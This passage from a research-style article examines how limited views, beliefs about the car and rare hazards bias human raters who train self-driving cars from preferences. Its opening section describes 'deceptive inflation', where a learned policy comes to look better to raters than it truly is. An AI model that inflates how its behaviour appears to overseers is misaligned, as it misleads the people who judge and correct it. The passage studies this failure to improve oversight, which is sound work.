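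Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when a system learns from raters with a limited view. They kept the usual choice formula, but assumed that raters compare the rewards they expect given what they can see:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[R | view of A] − E[R | view of B]))).

Here E[R | view of A] is the average reward over everything the rater thinks might have been happening in clip A. The learning program is designed as if the rater saw everything, so it treats this average as the true reward. With enough comparisons, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater.

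To apply this to the van, suppose slowing down has a reward of −2.4, for the seconds lost. Passing at 50 km/h has a reward of 0 if nobody is behind the van and −300 if a child is there, because the child might step out. One van in 100 hides a child, and the car's sensors always detect the child. The best policy is to slow down only when a child is there. But a fast pass looks the same to the rater whether or not there is a child, so the program gives both cases the same reward, which depends on how often the rater thinks vans hide children.

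| Rater's belief | Apparent reward of passing fast | Apparent reward of slowing down | What the car learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 van in 1,000 hides a child | −0.3 | −2.4 | Always pass fast |
| 1 van in 100 (correct) | −3 | −2.4 | Always slow down |
| 1 van in 50 | −6 | −2.4 | Always slow down |

The car does not learn to use its sensor data in any of these cases. If the rater is too relaxed, the car drives at 50 km/h past children it has detected. If the rater is correct or too cautious, the car slows down for every van, which is safe but wastes time.

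Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and they overestimate its performance more. The term doesn't imply that the system intends to mislead anyone. In the second failure, overjustification, the learned policy gives up some true reward so that raters underestimate its driving less. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't the best one, the learned policy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater. Newer methods that skip the explicit reward function have the same problem.

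Developers could try to correct for this by telling the program what raters can see and what they believe. Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated raters on four versions of a software-installation task. The standard method failed in all four, and the corrected method found the best policy in three.

The correction is limited because the choices lack some of the information needed. With the correct belief, the rater's choices show that a fast pass is worth −3 on average. That fits a reward of 0 with nobody there and −300 with a child, but it fits −4 and +96 equally well, since 0.99 × (−4) + 0.01 × 96 = −3. No number of further comparisons of this kind would distinguish the two sets of rewards, and a car trained on the second set would speed up when it detected a hidden child.

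Developers can avoid the problem by building in the assumption that hidden children matter as much as visible ones, or by showing raters what the sensors detected. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work by studying when a model of the rater's beliefs leaves no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that, in those cases, small mistakes about what raters believe cause only small mistakes in the learned reward. Learning what real raters believe about parked vans would still take a separate study.

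A limited view does no harm if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves. If the car always slows down for hidden children, such a rater can infer that nobody was there when it passes quickly. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic, but raters do make assumptions about how well a car drives, and these can affect their choices even when nothing is hidden.

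### How capable the rater thinks the car is

In the van example, both cars took a second to react, about as long as an attentive person might. If the faster car reacted in half a second, it would hit the child at 32 km/h instead of 48, and if it reacted in a tenth of a second, at about 5 km/h. So a rater who thinks the car has superhuman reflexes has some reason to be less worried about 50 km/h, but the rater can't tell from an uneventful clip how quickly the car reacts.

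*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of assumption. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's choices. In one example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if a rater chooses it and the trained car can't follow the path exactly, the car may go over the edge.

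They argue that raters should judge each action by how well things would go if the car itself carried on from there, with all its limitations. The right car to imagine is the best one that the training could produce, which may be far from perfect. They also prove a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained system's total reward falls by at most

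δ / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the loss could be up to 100 times δ. The proof covers only simple systems with a separate entry for every situation, and assumes that raters never make random errors. A more detailed version weights each mistake by how often the system reaches the situation. Mistakes about rare situations therefore cost little on average, unless δ is very large, as it would be for a child's life.

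The researchers also simulated a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, and trained agents on the choices of simulated raters. An agent that made a random move half of the time scored −8.45 on average when the rater thought it was flawless, and −7.36 when the rater knew about the random moves. A flawless agent scored 7.92 when the rater knew it was flawless, and 3.47 when the rater expected random moves half of the time. But an agent that made random moves 10% of the time did better with a rater who thought it was flawless than with one who knew about the random moves.

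To test whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recorded pairs of clips in a driving simulator. In both clips of a pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time, broke no laws and hit nothing. In one clip, it saved time in a way that could go wrong if it drove less well, and in the other it drove more carefully. For example, one pair showed the car overtaking a slow car in one clip and waiting behind it in the other.

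Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking successfully. Others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing into obstacles, and a third group watched no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs.

People who had seen the bad driving were more likely to prefer the careful clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If ties are ignored, a randomly chosen person from the first group would lean further towards caution than a randomly chosen person from the second about 66% of the time. The group that had watched no video didn't differ significantly from either.

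The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the attention checks and other filters, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They also used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in, so it isn't clear how raters judge when they are unsure, as they often would be about a hidden hazard.

A video of a crash may change what people think of that particular car, or it may just remind them that cars crash. Participants' written comments about the car's skills were more negative after the bad driving, so their opinion of the car did change, but general wariness could still explain their choices. Showing participants a video of a different car crashing would help separate the two explanations.

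If the first explanation is right, two raters can agree completely about how bad a collision would be and how often children step out, and still disagree about whether to overtake or wait. The usual choice formula would treat this disagreement as random error or a difference in values. Answers collected years apart would also be hard to compare, because people's trust in self-driving cars may have changed.

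Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a car's known limitations and showing them a representative sample of its current driving. They warn that a developer could manipulate raters' answers by leaving out failures. Even an honest sample might mislead raters about the parked van. If a child steps out once in 10,000 passes, a few minutes of typical driving will almost certainly not show how the car responds, and raters would have to guess that from how well it overtakes.

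## Rare hazards among many safe clips

The rarity of hazards causes two problems for a developer who wants raters to judge danger. First, few clips contain dangerous events. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats this rarity, combined with the huge variety of driving situations, as the root reason self-driving cars are hard to make safe. Second, people who seldom see hazards miss a larger share of those that do appear. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain what the observer is looking for.

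The first problem is severe if the clips come from ordinary driving. Song and Wolfe (2024) point out in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* that someone who drives for an hour will probably have no collisions or near-collisions. Ten thousand ten-second clips cover about 28 hours. If a near-collision happened once every 100 hours, there would be a 76% chance that none of the clips contained one.

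A developer with enough money can keep collecting clips until some hazards turn up. This doesn't help with the second problem, because hazards would still make up the same tiny share of the clips each rater sees.

### Being able to tell, and being willing to say

The Chinese drivers who responded to fewer hazards than British drivers were just as good as the British drivers at predicting what would happen next. Signal detection theory separates a viewer's ability to distinguish dangerous and safe clips from their willingness to say "hazard". It assumes that every clip gives the viewer some evidence of danger. Clips with hazards give more on average, but some safe clips give more than some hazardous ones, so the viewer needs a threshold and says "hazard" when the evidence exceeds it.

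Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them, so a high value means that the viewer is reluctant to say "hazard". Researchers calculate both from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of hazards the viewer reports, F is the share of safe clips the viewer calls hazardous (false alarms), and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

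Suppose Ann reports 82 of 100 hazards and raises 9 false alarms in 100 safe clips. Her d′ is 2.3 and her c is 0.2. Ben reports 60 of the hazards and raises one false alarm, which gives him a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 1.0. Ben misses more than twice as many hazards as Ann, although he is slightly better at telling hazardous clips from safe ones.

Ben's caution can be sensible. If 4% of clips contain a hazard, there are 24 safe clips for each dangerous one. A viewer who wants as many correct answers as possible should say "hazard" only when the evidence is at least 24 times as likely to come from a dangerous clip as from a safe one. With a d′ of 2.5, the ideal c is about 1.3, which is higher than Ben's. But this calculation assumes that a missed collision and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 24 times as bad, the two ratios cancel and the best threshold is back at the midpoint.

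### A third of a second of road

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the prevalence effect in five online experiments with licensed drivers. The first four experiments had 16 participants each, and the fifth had 32. All participants were aged 20 to 35 and lived in Canada, the United States or Britain.

Viewers watched 333-millisecond dashcam clips and said whether each contained a hazard, meaning something the driver would have to respond to, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. The hazard clips ended just before the driver visibly reacted, so viewers couldn't use the driver's braking or swerving as a clue.

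Each participant completed two sessions on different days. In the first four experiments, one session had hazards in 220 of 440 clips (50%) and the other in 20 of 500 (4%). In the fifth, the hazard rates were 10% and 1%.

| Experiment | Misses when hazards were rarer | Misses when they were more common |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Correct" or "incorrect" after every clip | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| 2. No feedback on individual clips | 26.6% | 23.6% |
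| 3. Feedback only after a missed hazard | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| 4. As in 1, with a chance to change the answer | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| 5. As in 1, with hazards in 1% or 10% of clips | 56.9% | 36.6% |

In the first experiment, people were more than twice as likely to miss a hazard when hazards were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. They could still tell the clips apart about as well (average d′ was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare), but they were less willing to say "hazard" (c rose from 0.24 to 0.99).

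Feedback made a large difference. When hazards are rare, people who get feedback after every clip mostly learn that "no hazard" was correct. In the experiment without feedback, misses rose by only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants in that experiment knew that hazards would be relatively rare, so knowing this doesn't seem to be enough to produce the full effect.

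The fourth experiment let people correct their responses, to test whether they were just pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. Most of the effect remained. In the fifth, half the participants were warned in writing that people often overlook rare events and told to look for the rare hazards. This made no significant difference, but a modest benefit could have gone undetected because each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session. For the same reason, the 56.9% figure is based on only 160 viewings of a hazard.

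### Hazards that look very dangerous

Song and Wolfe checked whether people miss only the marginal cases, such as a car edging slightly out of its lane. They combined the results of the five experiments with ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored how hazardous each clip looked from 0 to 1, and divided the hazards into quarters.

With feedback after every clip, the miss rate was higher when hazards were rare, by 32 percentage points in the least hazardous quarter and 12 points in the most hazardous quarter. The 12-point rise at least doubled the miss rate, because people missed very few of the hazards in that quarter when hazards were common.

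The evidence for the most hazardous quarter is weaker in the other experiments. When people could change their answers, the rise was only 6 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Song and Wolfe think some of the misses in this quarter were slips of the finger. Raters who can correct an answer before submitting it would avoid those.

Song and Wolfe also found a small effect of rarity without feedback, which the original analysis hadn't detected. They calculated how hazardous a clip had to look before people were as likely to call it a hazard as not. Rarity raised this level by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 with none, so withholding feedback probably shrinks the effect without removing it.

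The ratings measure perceived risk after the same third of a second, so a van with a child hidden behind it would probably have scored low.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorting dots into blue and purple began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue when blue dots became rare. They received no feedback, and most raters of driving clips don't either, so a rater who sees only gentle driving might start to find ordinary gaps alarming. Song and Wolfe looked for this effect in the road clips and didn't find it. They suggest road scenes may vary too much for it to happen.

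### From one brief clip to a pair of longer ones

None of these experiments asked anyone to compare two trajectories, so we can only infer how far the results apply to pairwise queries. In those queries, raters see several seconds of video, can often replay it, and choose between two clips instead of saying yes or no.

Longer clips should make hazards easier to recognise. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), drivers watched one- to five-second clips from the same collection. They correctly located 94% of hazards when every clip contained one and 92% when half did. They responded an average of 0.28 seconds after the hazard began when every clip contained one, and 1.67 seconds when half did. Lower prevalence may not fully explain the delay, because the experiment with fewer hazards also included false warning sounds and a different task. Song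 and Wolfe conclude that both prevalences were high enough to avoid the low prevalence effect. The study therefore shows that people can locate hazards well in clips a few seconds long when hazards are common, but it does not show how well they do when hazards are rare.

More time probably won't remove the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Neither time limits nor expertise reliably affected this shift. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

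Experts with as much time as they want still miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. The six knew that the second reading was a study, so prevalence wasn't the only difference. But people would presumably take more care over what they believe are real patients, and all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the first reading.

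People seem to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in moving displays. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that rarity reduced detection by a similar amount in still and moving displays. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022), people watched 35 slowly changing coloured discs for 15 minutes at a time and pressed a key whenever one turned green. They missed a larger share of these changes when there were 10 in a session than when there were 60.

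A replay option helps only if raters suspect that a clip contains a hazard. Raters who have just watched 200 uneventful pairs have little reason to replay one, especially if they are paid per answer.

The lack of feedback should help more, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift in people's criteria considerably larger. Developers normally can't tell raters whether they were right, since a preference has no correct answer. But if a developer adds test questions with known answers and nearly all of them are about safe driving, the feedback will teach raters not to expect danger.

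Asking people to choose between two clips could help most of all, since comparisons should cancel out people's general reluctance to call things dangerous. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* notes that researchers often consider such choices unaffected by how much evidence a person needs before saying yes. People can still favour one position, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains, but developers can cancel this out by randomising which clip comes first.

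If a rater had to say which of two clips contained a hazard, the theory predicts the share of correct answers from sensitivity alone:

P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The d′ values from the first road experiment give 95% when hazards are common and 96% when they are rare. If this carried over to trajectories, the low prevalence effect would disappear.

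But most raters have to say which clip is better. Danger affects that choice only if they judge something in one clip dangerous enough to outweigh the other car's slower progress or rougher braking. This yes-or-no judgement brings the threshold back into the comparison. Radiologists can similarly miss incidental findings, such as a broken rib when they are looking for pneumonia (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017, *How did I miss that?*). A rater looking for the more pleasant drive may miss a cyclist in the same way.

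Comparing trajectories in pairs can help raters notice a hazard, because a close pass stands out next to a wide one. It doesn't help when both cars fail to react to the same hazard, because there is no contrast to notice.

### Ten thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, some with a hazard in one of the two clips. The miss rates for single clips give a rough idea of how many of these hazards raters would miss. These rates all come from experiments that gave feedback after every clip, so they are probably too high for typical raters.

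| Share of pairs with a hazard | Pairs with a hazard | Miss rate | Missed | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 56.9% | 57 | 43 |
| 4% | 400 | 39.7% | 159 | 241 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 36.6% | 366 | 634 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 18.2% | 910 | 4,090 |

Raising the share of hazardous clips from 1% to 50% leads raters to notice about 95 times as many hazards, because there are 50 times as many to notice and raters notice a proportion 1.9 times as large. Most of the gain therefore comes from having more hazards to notice. Without feedback, the gain from better noticing would be even smaller. At 4%, the miss rate from the second experiment gives 106 missed hazards instead of 159.

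The second problem has more effect on which clip wins. Suppose the dangerous car is also the quicker one, and raters always prefer it if they miss the hazard and reject it if they notice. The dangerous car then gets 18% of the votes when hazard prevalence is 50%, but wins with 57% when prevalence is 1%.

Asking more people makes misses more common when each rater is more likely than not to miss the hazard. If seven raters judge each pair independently, and each has a 56.9% chance of missing the hazard, the majority will miss it 65% of the time. If each has an 18.2% chance, the majority will miss it only 2% of the time. Real raters don't make independent mistakes, because some hazards are harder to see than others, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

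Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same reversal in data from students who looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. When 25% were cancerous, the vote did better than individuals.

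### Adding hazards to the set

The obvious remedy is to add dangerous scenes until they make up a much larger share of the comparisons. Waymo's dataset of rare scenarios is one source. Active query selection also changes the mix of scenes, but it doesn't necessarily increase the share of dangerous ones.

Enrichment helps with both problems, because raters see more hazards and become more willing to report them. That willingness can outlast the enriched set. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed judgements by several hundred people who used an online app to label pictures of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. After a block of 80 pictures with feedback, half of them showing cancer, people were more willing to report cancer in the next block. The change was as strong in the second half of that block as in the first. Blocks without feedback had no clear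 effect on the next block.

Starting each session with a practice round full of hazards may not be enough if the main set is unchanged and raters then get feedback on a long run of safe clips. Every session in the road experiments began with 40 practice clips, half of them hazardous, and people still missed more hazards when hazards became rare.

Epping and colleagues mixed such practice into the work in a field experiment with 290 people on the same labelling app. Twenty percent of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. One in three pictures was a test item with feedback, and either 20% or 50% of these items showed cancerous cells. People who got the 50% mix missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled pictures but raised more false alarms.

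The main drawback of enrichment is false alarms. If raters kept the threshold they had at 50% prevalence while judging 10,000 pairs of which only 1% contained a hazard, they would notice 82 of the 100 hazards. But at a false alarm rate of 8.6%, they would also see danger in about 850 of the 9,900 safe pairs, so only one alarm in 11 would be real. That may be worthwhile where a miss could mean a death. But each false alarm counts against driving that was safe, and enough of them would train a car to hesitate at gaps it could easily take.

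An enriched set can also mislead raters about how common hazards are. If a child steps out in half the clips with a parked van, raters will reasonably conclude that vans often hide children, and will want the car to crawl past every van. This matters less for visible hazards, because raters don't have to guess how likely they are.

Changing the mix of scenes may also change the learned reward, even if every rater answers perfectly. The mix wouldn't bias a reward function that could represent people's preferences exactly. Real features are too crude for that, so the program finds the feature weights that work best for the most common scenes. A developer can restore the original mix by counting hazard pairs less and safe pairs more. Going from 50% hazards back to 1% would mean counting each hazard pair 0.02 times and each safe pair 1.98 times. This corrects the proportions, but it can't undo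 a change in the raters' thresholds, and it gives the hazards very little influence again.

Finally, a developer can add only the hazards it knows how to find. If it fills a set with cars cutting in, raters may get better at noticing those but remain poor at noticing a pedestrian. Chan and Chan also had people watch for two targets at once, one common and one rare, who missed the rare one more often. In a driving simulator study by Beanland and colleagues, people told to report buses and motorcycles were slower to detect whichever was less common. The developer would need to check the miss rate for each type of hazard, because the overall rate would mostly reflect the common ones.

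## Smoothness, progress and assertiveness as reasons for choosing

A rater who notices every hazard may still choose a clip for another reason. Every clip shows how smoothly and confidently the car drives, but few show obvious danger, so developers might reasonably suspect that raters mainly reward smooth or confident driving. The harm would depend on how often such driving is also safer.

### Six pairs of clips

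Smooth driving avoids hard acceleration and braking, and also high jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Rothenhäusler et al. (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, calculate these from a car's speed v and its rate of turn ω:

forward acceleration = (v now − v before) / Δt

sideways acceleration = v × ω

jerk = (acceleration now − acceleration before) / Δt,

where Δt is the time between measurements. If a car's braking builds up from zero to 3 metres per second squared over a full second, the jerk is 3 metres per second cubed. If it builds up in a tenth of a second, the jerk is 30, and the passengers feel a jolt. People differ in how much they will put up with. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark for driving styles, therefore tolerates more acceleration and jerk from an aggressive style than from a conservative one.

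Smoother driving is often safer. Suppose two cars approach a queue at 50 km/h. One starts braking 48 metres away, at 2 m/s², and the other waits until it is 16 metres away and brakes at 6 m/s². Both stop in time on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the second car would need 24 metres to stop and would hit the queue. But if a pedestrian steps into the road, the safer car may be the rougher one. Suppose one car brakes as hard as it can and stops two metres short, while the other steers smoothly around the pedestrian with half a metre to spare. The second car gives a more comfortable ride, but it would hit the pedestrian if they took one more step.

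Progress is how far the car gets along its route in a given time. A car joining a motorway at 90 km/h makes more progress than one joining at 50 km/h, and is usually safer too. If a lorry is 40 metres behind and doing 100 km/h, its time to collision is 14 seconds with the faster car and 3 seconds with the slower one. But a slower car is safer when passing a parked van that might hide a child.

Assertiveness is a willingness to take a gap or go first instead of waiting. Suppose a car needs four seconds to cross a junction. If the next vehicle is eight seconds away, crossing at once is safer than creeping out and stopping halfway. If the next vehicle is five seconds away, an assertive car gets across with one second to spare, so waiting is safer.

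In ordinary traffic, the smoother car is probably also the safer one in most pairs. If so, a rater who cared only about smoothness would usually choose the safer car, and a developer who checked those choices against a risk measure might conclude that the rater was good at judging risk.

### What passengers want

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to prefer less assertive cars when they tried several. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four cars. One drove aggressively, one defensively, one replayed the student's own driving and one replayed another student's. The students didn't know that any of the driving was their own.

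The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as following distance, the gap left when changing lanes, and speed in turns. Students gave their highest ratings to styles that were significantly more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012).

This preference depended on the situation and was significant in only two of the four tests. In another, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car, several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, and students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One student said a car "gave a lot of room", more than the student would have left, but the car was replaying that student's own driving. In each test, at least 80% of students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but about half or more failed to identify their actual style.

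The study is good evidence against a general preference for assertive driving, but it doesn't show that the students chose the defensive car because it was safer. A car that keeps its distance and brakes early is also more comfortable. Basu and colleagues asked the students to rate comfort and safety separately, which might have helped distinguish the two reasons, but reported only the ratings of preference and of similarity to the student's own driving.

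A larger survey found a similar preference. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their driving, and most wanted a self-driving car that drove like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). But Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted the technology wanted a car about as aggressive as they were. Respondents were describing an imagined car, so their answers are weaker evidence than choices between rides.

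Passengers also have reasons for caution that raters lack. Basu and colleagues connect their result to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. A rater watching a clip isn't in control either, but has nothing to fear from a crash and may get bored watching a car follow a slow lorry.

A rater could also judge a trajectory from the point of view of someone outside the car. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) argue in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that developers largely overlook this point of view. They had people in a driving simulator merge near an automated car, then measured how safe they felt. An assertive merge might please the passenger but frighten the driver who has to brake for it.

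### Smoothness as a sign of safety

Raters may favour smooth driving because they think it is safer, rather than because they put comfort ahead of safety. An exploratory analysis in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) suggested that people felt safer when the car's trajectory had less jerk and when the car took longer to overtake, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to their scenario. A possible explanation, from one of the experts consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), is that people may take harsh braking as a sign that the car has lost control.

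A developer would need to know whether raters are knowingly putting comfort first or using smoothness to judge safety. Instructions to put safety first might change the first group's choices, but the second group would follow them and still choose the car that moved smoothly around the pedestrian.

### Slower and faster cars in DriveCritic

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether people reward progress. Its dataset uses scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving systems on recorded traffic. Each comparison pairs the path a trained human driver took with an alternative from a fixed library of trajectories. Raters see four seconds of driving, drawn as eight dots on a bird's-eye view.

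NAVSIM scores progress as

progress = min(1, distance covered / reference distance),

where the reference is the distance a standard rule-based planner would cover. If the planner would cover 30 metres in the four seconds, a car that covers 21 metres scores 0.7.

In 503 of the test pairs, the human driver's trajectory had a progress score of 0.75 or less and the alternative scored at least 0.2 higher. Both trajectories had perfect scores for everything else, including collisions, time to collision and comfort. The slower human trajectory won in 304 of these pairs (60%).

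This counts against the idea that raters always reward progress, but the paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in automated driving, labelled the whole test set alone. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure agreement between raters. They also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, so the 60% excludes scenes in which the labeller had no clear preference.

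The slower path was also always the human one, and the labeller may have liked human paths for other reasons. A trained driver responds to the particular scene, while a path from a library may fit it less well. In another 663 pairs, one car left its lane and got further than the other, which stayed in its lane. The labeller chose the human path in 92% of these pairs, and Song and colleagues report that it was nearly always preferred whether it left the lane or stayed in it. The researchers would also have needed pairs in which the human path was faster and nothing else differed to find out whether the labeller preferred slower driving itself.

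Two trajectories with perfect scores may still differ in safety. A car that leaves a cyclist one metre of space and a car that leaves two metres can both pass a collision check. The human driver may also have slowed down for something the scores don't measure, such as a parked van. Some of the 304 choices could therefore reflect good judgement of risk, while others could reflect courtesy or a preference for calm driving.

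A later version of the benchmark may have lost these choices altogether. *DriveJudge* removed the ambiguous pairs, leaving 862 of the original 1,166. It reports that a measure favouring whichever trajectory is closer to the human driver's was right on 70.53% of the remaining pairs. One trajectory in every pair is the human driver's, so this measure always picks it, and the human path must have been preferred in 608 of those pairs. That is 304 fewer than the 912 in the full test set, which equals the number of pairs removed.

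Both totals fell by 304. If the labels stayed the same, the human path had won every removed pair, and 304 is also the number of progress-only pairs that the slower car won. These were probably the pairs removed. If so, a model could get all the remaining progress-only pairs right by always choosing the faster car. The labels are in some doubt because *DriveJudge* says that GPT-4 produced them and people checked them, whereas Song and colleagues say that the main author labelled the test set.

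### Training a car to be aggressive

Some developers want a car that can drive assertively for people who like that. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present TrajHF, a method for adapting a driving system to a particular style. To find scenes in which style mattered, they sorted records of drivers taking over from an automated system into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They then used automatic rules to pick the moments when the car significantly changed speed or direction, and had people check a random sample.

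The method could in principle handle defensive driving too, but the 4,489 clips in the preference dataset used in the experiments contain only aggressive driving. The training rewarded the system for staying close to the aggressive human driver's path, both on average and at the end of the trajectory, and did not use pairwise choices.

Afterwards, five professional annotators compared trajectories from the original and adapted systems in 199 scenes where the original had strayed from the intended style. They chose which of the two trajectories matched that style better, or called a tie, without knowing which system had produced which. The adapted system won or tied in 75% of comparisons.

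This result shows that people can recognise aggressive driving, but it doesn't show whether they prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, the original system follows some vulnerable road users, while the adapted one overtakes them by moving into the opposite lane, where there is another vehicle. An annotator who thought overtaking was dangerous here should still have voted for it, because it was the more aggressive choice.

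Li and colleagues didn't report a separate measure of safety for the adapted system. They report a NAVSIM score of 94 out of 100, which takes account of collisions, but for a model trained without the company's driving data. For the aggressive version, the results cover distance from the human driver's path, the variety of trajectories and the annotators' votes on style. The system could have become more dangerous without any of these getting worse.

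The takeovers themselves may be better evidence of what people want, since the drivers were in the car and could feel how it drove. But a driver who takes over because the car is "too conservative" usually gets past the obstacle without a crash, and so never learns whether there was a good reason to wait.

### A jolt that hardly shows

Raters who watch clips can't feel acceleration, so it is doubtful that they reward the kind of smoothness that matters to a passenger. Song and colleagues left one of NAVSIM's comfort scores out of their analysis because comfort is subjective and hard to assess by eye. The Reasonable Crowd reports a similar difficulty with speed, which people found hard to judge from its animations.

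A jolt may be barely visible, as a calculation for two cars travelling at the same speed shows. One car increases its braking steadily from zero to 3 metres per second squared over one second. The other waits for almost half a second, then reaches the same braking in a tenth of a second. Once both are braking fully, their speeds are equal again, and their positions never differ by more than about 12 centimetres. The second car's jerk is ten times as high, but nobody could tell the clips apart in a bird's-eye view where each car is a few millimetres long.

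Raters can see other things that people associate with a smooth ride, such as whether the car holds a steady line, how often it stops, and how directly it heads for its destination. Some participants in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, for example, may have preferred straighter paths. A car could look steady in all these ways and still jolt its passengers whenever it braked. It could also look unsteady for a good reason, such as moving over to give a cyclist more room.

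Studies in stationary simulators have part of the same problem. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, the students sat at a table in front of a projection screen, and the researchers note that the lack of motion may have limited the students' sense of speed. If the students had felt the car cornering, they might have liked the aggressive car even less.

### Varying risk and smoothness separately

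Researchers would need to vary risk and smoothness independently to find out how much raters care about each. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops 4.5 metres from a pedestrian on a crossing. If the driver starts the same braking 0.4 seconds later, the car stops only half a metre away. The ride feels the same, but there is much less room for error. If the brakes were 10% weaker than expected, the car that braked later would need almost two metres more to stop and would hit the pedestrian.

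The researchers could then make a rougher version of each clip with the sudden braking described above, which moves the stopping point by only 12 centimetres. That gives four clips of the same scene, which can be paired in six ways.

Suppose that in the usual choice formula, with β = 1, the safer stop adds 1 to the reward and the smoother ride adds 1.5. Raters would then choose as follows:

| Difference between the clips | Raters who choose the safer clip |
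|---|---|
| Only the risk differs | 73% |
| The safer clip is also smoother | 92% |
| The safer clip is rougher | 38% |

If a dataset had nine pairs of the second kind for every one of the third, raters would choose the safer clip 87% of the time overall. This would look like good evidence that they put safety first, although most of them would choose the more dangerous car whenever it was smoother. The pairs that differ in only one respect would show how much weight raters gave each quality.

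Researchers could show one group the clips and have another ride through the same stops in a moving simulator. If only the riders penalised the sudden braking, jerk would probably not be what makes the viewers call a car smooth. They could test progress the same way by varying how long the car waits before moving off again.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with pairs of clips, though a few studies have done parts of it. *CHOP* (2026) used pairwise choices to improve how a mobile robot avoids obstacles, which suggests that the choices carried some information about collisions. But annotators had to consider both collision risk and progress towards the goal when choosing the "safer or more appropriate" path, so it's unclear from their choices how much weight they gave each one.

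*PersonaDrive* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varied urgency and comfort separately. It used a language model to create nine driving styles, from hurried and rough to leisurely and gentle, and paired each trajectory with a passenger's request. Thirteen people matched these pairs to the right style 86% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. But a request might mention a badly burned child who couldn't tolerate bumps, so people could have identified many of the styles without looking at the trajectory.

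Collision risk changed along with driving style. The table shows the trained system's trajectory scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, where 100 is best.

| | Rough ride | Medium | Gentle ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 66.9 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
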